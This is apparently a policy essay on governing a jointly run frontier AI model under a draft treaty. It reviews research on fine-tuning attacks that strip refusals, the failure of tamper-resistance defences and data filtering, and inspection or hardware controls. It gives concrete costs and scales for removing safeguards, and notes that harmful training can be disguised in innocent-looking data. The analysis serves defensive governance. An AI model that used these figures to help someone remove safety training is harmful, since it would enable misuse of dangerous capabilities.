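Partners in a joint facility have to agree on how the model should behave as well as how capable it should be. Each will worry that another country's engineers might train the model to favour that country, and all have reason to stop it helping terrorists. Under Forethought's draft treaty, setting limits on the model's guiding principles is a major decision, and the draft suggests that these limits should rule out loyalty to any single country or person. It also counts a model as secure only if nobody can realistically alter it to make it unsafe.

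During training, partners can enforce such an agreement by checking the data and refusing to approve a run, but they lose this power once one of them has the weights file. Developers usually add safeguards late, by fine-tuning a model already trained on a huge amount of text. This teaches the model to refuse certain requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so further fine-tuning can make that knowledge accessible again. Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a capability is extremely hard to remove once the base model has it.

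### How small a fine-tuning job can be

Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. At the 15% to 35% of peak speed that Epoch AI assumes for this kind of work, eight H100s would finish in 6 to 14 hours, which would cost about $200 to $450 at $4 per chip-hour. Eight H100s don't have enough memory to update every weight in the usual way, but developers often train a small set of extra weights instead, which takes much less memory.

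Forethought's approval threshold of 10²⁷ operations is about 17 million times as high. The draft treaty doesn't say whether the original training counts towards the total when someone fine-tunes a finished model. If the original training counted, every change to a very large joint model would need approval, but inspectors would still have to detect a job that uses eight chips for half a day.

Adding major new abilities usually takes far more computation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a massive shift from pre-training, the initial training on text, to reinforcement learning. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, so 18 months of improvement came from later training alone. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, a maker of coding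 tools, disclosed using more computation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training on its Composer 1.5 model. Reinforcement learning's share of computation at the largest labs is uncertain because, according to Epoch AI, public data on scaling it up is thin. The trend is towards bigger runs, though. Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) compares the resources that complete frontier post-training now requires with those that pre-training seemed to require in early 2023.

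Runs of that size are hard to hide. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train and reinforcement learning accounts for a tenth of them, that stage takes 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5% to 20% of their peak speed during reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of the time generating answers. At those speeds, eight chips would need at least 200 years, while 10,000 chips would need two to eight months. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a data centre of that size. A partner that wants to teach the model a range of difficult new skills therefore runs a much greater risk of discovery than one that wants to remove a refusal.

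However, the inspectors would have to look for the chips, because even this run is only a hundredth of Forethought's threshold. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cites Anthropic's chief science officer as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Under the draft, their entire training could have gone ahead without approval. Forethought allows for the threshold to change as methods improve, but any threshold low enough to cover small fine-tuning jobs would also cover ordinary AI work.

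### Safeguards added after training

If inspectors can't find the fine-tuning, the partners might try to build a model that resists it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test so far, applied nine kinds of tampering to each of 21 openly available models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, five of which already had special defences. For each combination of model and tampering, the researchers searched many settings for the most damaging one. They scored how fully the altered model complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1, and counted only versions that kept at least 90% of their score on a general knowledge test.

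Every model had at least one altered version that scored above 0.74. Of the five defended models, the one with the lowest worst-case score had also been made less capable by its defence. Before any tampering, it got only 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the same model without the defence. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks. In early trials on larger models, a model with 32 billion weights scored 0.86 after fine-tuning on 64 examples, and one with 70 billion scored 0.93.

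Some defences against fine-tuning are weaker than their inventors' tests suggest. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) classifies fifteen of them, re-tests six, and finds that the protection wears away as fine-tuning continues. Whoever is fine-tuning the model decides how long to continue, and most attackers who can run 100 rounds can also run 1,000. Attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from a model have also failed. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), researchers have undone leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. The framework describes mathematically verifiable limits as promising, but nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier model.

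### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The partners could remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it and can't reveal it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a small AI classifier to review some of these documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation and did not measurably harm the models' other abilities.

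The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a test of knowledge related to biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the kind of text they had filtered out. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is still a small effort, about one eighteen-hundredth of the tokens used in the original training. They expect getting good data to be the greater obstacle, noting that their dataset and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

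Filtering also has gaps unrelated to fine-tuning. The filtered models could use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. An additional safeguard blocked this, but no model withstood fine-tuning and such prompts together. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. If so, it can't keep a model neutral between countries. It would probably also be a poor way to limit hacking skills, because they overlap so much with ordinary programming.

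Later experiments had mixed results. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents out of the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. On medical text, the largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. It was also ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading method for making models forget. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging for its use in frontier models.

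Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, also found that filtering hurt larger models more. They trained models of up to 3 billion weights on protein sequences that excluded viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the viral proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of chip time. Recovery cost more for larger models and required fine-tuning equal to a larger share of their original training, which contradicts a finding by Rathi and Radford on language models. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had the data could undo the filtering in O'Brien's models for less than $100.

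In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether filtered models were ever resistant to fine-tuning. Different sets of weights can give exactly the same answers, and fine-tuning works faster from some sets than from others. When Rosati and colleagues started from an equivalent set of weights, the filtered model relearned about as well as the unfiltered one had in the same number of steps. They could also slow down the unfiltered model's learning until it looked more resistant than the filtered one. These were a few short runs on one test, so they don't prove that filtering never helps, but they do show that partners can't judge how long a model would resist fine-tuning by measuring how little of the filtered information it contains.

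### What a state could do

A state has most of the resources that O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker to lack. Its weapons laboratories have their own records and specialists, and $200,000 is a trivial sum for a defence ministry. If undoing the filtering always took the same share of the original training compute, it would take about 5.5 × 10²² operations for a model trained with 10²⁶. A thousand H100-class chips could do that in two to four days. This is a guess extrapolated from a model with 6.9 billion weights, and studies disagree about how the share changes with model size. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the job would take only a few weeks.

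OpenAI has run the closest thing to a test with a state's resources. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, the company fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company gave the model web browsing for the biology tasks and trained it on security puzzles for hacking. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than OpenAI's o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the version with about 120 billion weights did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either field, even after the company fine-tuned it with some of the best training software available.

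This suggests that the starting model limits what fine-tuning can achieve, at least with the effort OpenAI made. That offers little reassurance for a joint facility, which would start from one of the best models in the world. The test also measured how dangerous an altered model could become, so it provides little evidence about whether a safeguard can prevent the alteration.

Filtering may still be worth doing, partly because a criminal group that stole a licensed copy would find good data much harder to get than a government would. Maiwald and colleagues also describe a related technique that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the network during training, so that the developer can cut that part out afterwards. One training run then yields a full model and a safer one. A joint facility could keep the full model under guard and send the safer one to licence holders. A partner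 that received only the safer model would have to supply the missing knowledge itself, which would be a burden for New Zealand but only a small one for the United States or China.

### What each kind of control would reveal

Since none of these safeguards would stop a determined state, the partners would have to control the fine-tuning itself. They could inspect licence holders, use chips that run only approved versions, or keep all fine-tuning inside the facility. Each requires partners to disclose different things:

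| Control | What a defence ministry would reveal | What a company or hospital would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Every modified model, and what its AI chips are doing | Its modified models, and probably some of its training data |
| Chips that run only approved versions | Each new version, to the people who approve it | The same, but little about daily use |
| Fine-tuning inside the facility | Its training examples, and so what it wants the model for | Its patient records, contracts or source code |

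### Inspecting licence holders

Belfield's scheme for domestic regulation includes a way to check data centres without reading their data. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late reply suggests that the chip is busy with undeclared work. The auditor learns only whether a chip is in use, not what it is doing. This could help to find a secret training run on chips that should be idle, but it would do little at a licence holder's data centre, where the chips are supposed to be busy serving customers.

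To find a forbidden fine-tuning job there, inspectors would have to know what each chip was doing. If a licence holder has 10,000 chips and the job takes 100 chip-hours, it uses slightly more than a millionth of the year's capacity. Inspectors who checked random chips at random moments would need about 600,000 checks for an even chance of catching it, and each check would have to distinguish fine-tuning from ordinary use. Only automatic monitoring of every chip could do this, and a defence ministry would be reluctant to allow it.

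Inspectors could also test the modified models. Belfield notes that independent testers may need the weights themselves, so a partner might have to hand its military version to people from eight other countries. It would also be hard to tell from a bad result whether the holder had broken the rules on purpose. Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that standard tests often fail to reveal such damage. A hospital could therefore break the rules by accident, and a ministry that broke them on purpose could claim it had done the same. The licence would have to penalise unsafe versions whatever the holder had intended.

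A ban on certain uses is even harder to enforce. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, which prohibited military use of its open models in its licence but allegedly could not prevent Chinese military use. A treaty with inspectors would be stronger than a company's licence, but the inspectors would see only the versions the holder showed them.

The partners could test how well inspection works by having a neutral team plant forbidden modifications at several licence holders, some in declared models and others in hidden ones. They would measure what share of these modifications the inspectors detected and how many permitted versions the inspectors wrongly rejected. The partners would first have to build much of the equipment for this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found little infrastructure for testing altered models, and identified only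 one frontier open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

### Chips that run only approved versions

The security processors that Aarne and Petrie describe could let a chip check a model's digital signature and block any version the partners hadn't approved. A partner would submit each new version for testing and could then use it privately. This is probably the least intrusive option for a company that updates its model twice a year. A defence ministry would still have to show others what it had built, unless the tests ran inside a sealed device that reported only whether the model had passed.

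The hardware would have to be almost perfect, because a few compromised chips are enough to break rules on fine-tuning. Eight could do the fine-tuning job described above, and at the testing rate Aarne and Petrie suggest, inspectors would have less than a 1% chance of finding any of them. The weights would also have to stay encrypted outside this hardware, because ordinary chips would run any version of the model.

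A user can also change what a model is able to do without modifying its weights, as the experiments with dangerous information in the prompt show. A ministry could give an approved model new instructions and secret documents, and the signature would still be valid. The chips could also enforce a filter on prompts and answers, but the partners would then have to agree on what a defence ministry may ask.

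Showing that the hardware works would require outsiders to try to break it. Aarne and Petrie want security researchers to receive randomly selected devices to attack. The partners could set the more specific task of running an altered model that nobody has signed, and give each country's experts a year to try before any real weights go onto the chips.

### Fine-tuning inside the facility

In the third arrangement, a partner sends its training examples to the facility, which fine-tunes, tests and runs the model on the partner's behalf. The modified weights never leave the facility. The operator can screen the examples, limit the length of training, and repair the safeguards afterwards. Hossain and colleagues note that defences used during or after fine-tuning require this kind of central control.

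They also ran an experiment that resembles such a service, though they designed it for another purpose. They limited fine-tuning to 64 steps and allowed only 2% of the examples to be harmful, as if an operator had caught most of the bad data. They adjusted two defences to suit these conditions. On one model with 8 billion weights, one defence reduced the harmfulness score after tampering from 0.56 to 0.07. On another, the same defence reduced it only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the unrestricted attack, every score stayed at 0.82 or higher. Limits on data and training time may therefore make weak defences useful, but the benefit varies a lot between models.

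Screening is imperfect because a partner can disguise its aim. Hossain and colleagues describe earlier attacks that hid harmful training in data that looked innocent enough to pass a company's checks. Strict limits would also hinder serious work. A partner that wanted a large reinforcement-learning run for its air defences would need far more than 64 steps, and the operator would have to understand the task well enough to judge it.

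The partner would have to trust the operator with its secrets as well. A navy that wanted the model to recognise submarines would have to supply its sonar recordings, and a bank might have to supply its customers' transactions. Some users could avoid this by keeping sensitive material in a separate database that the model consults when it answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could offer databases of dangerous knowledge this way, to trusted users only. The material would still pass through the facility's machines, but it would not become part of a model that others might copy.

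The partners could test the service by having each country submit ordinary jobs mixed with some that hid a forbidden aim. Judges would record how many of the disguised jobs got through, how much they changed the model, and how many legitimate jobs the operator turned away. A good result would apply only to partners that had no copy of the weights at home, because a partner with a copy could send its harmless jobs to the facility and run the forbidden ones itself.
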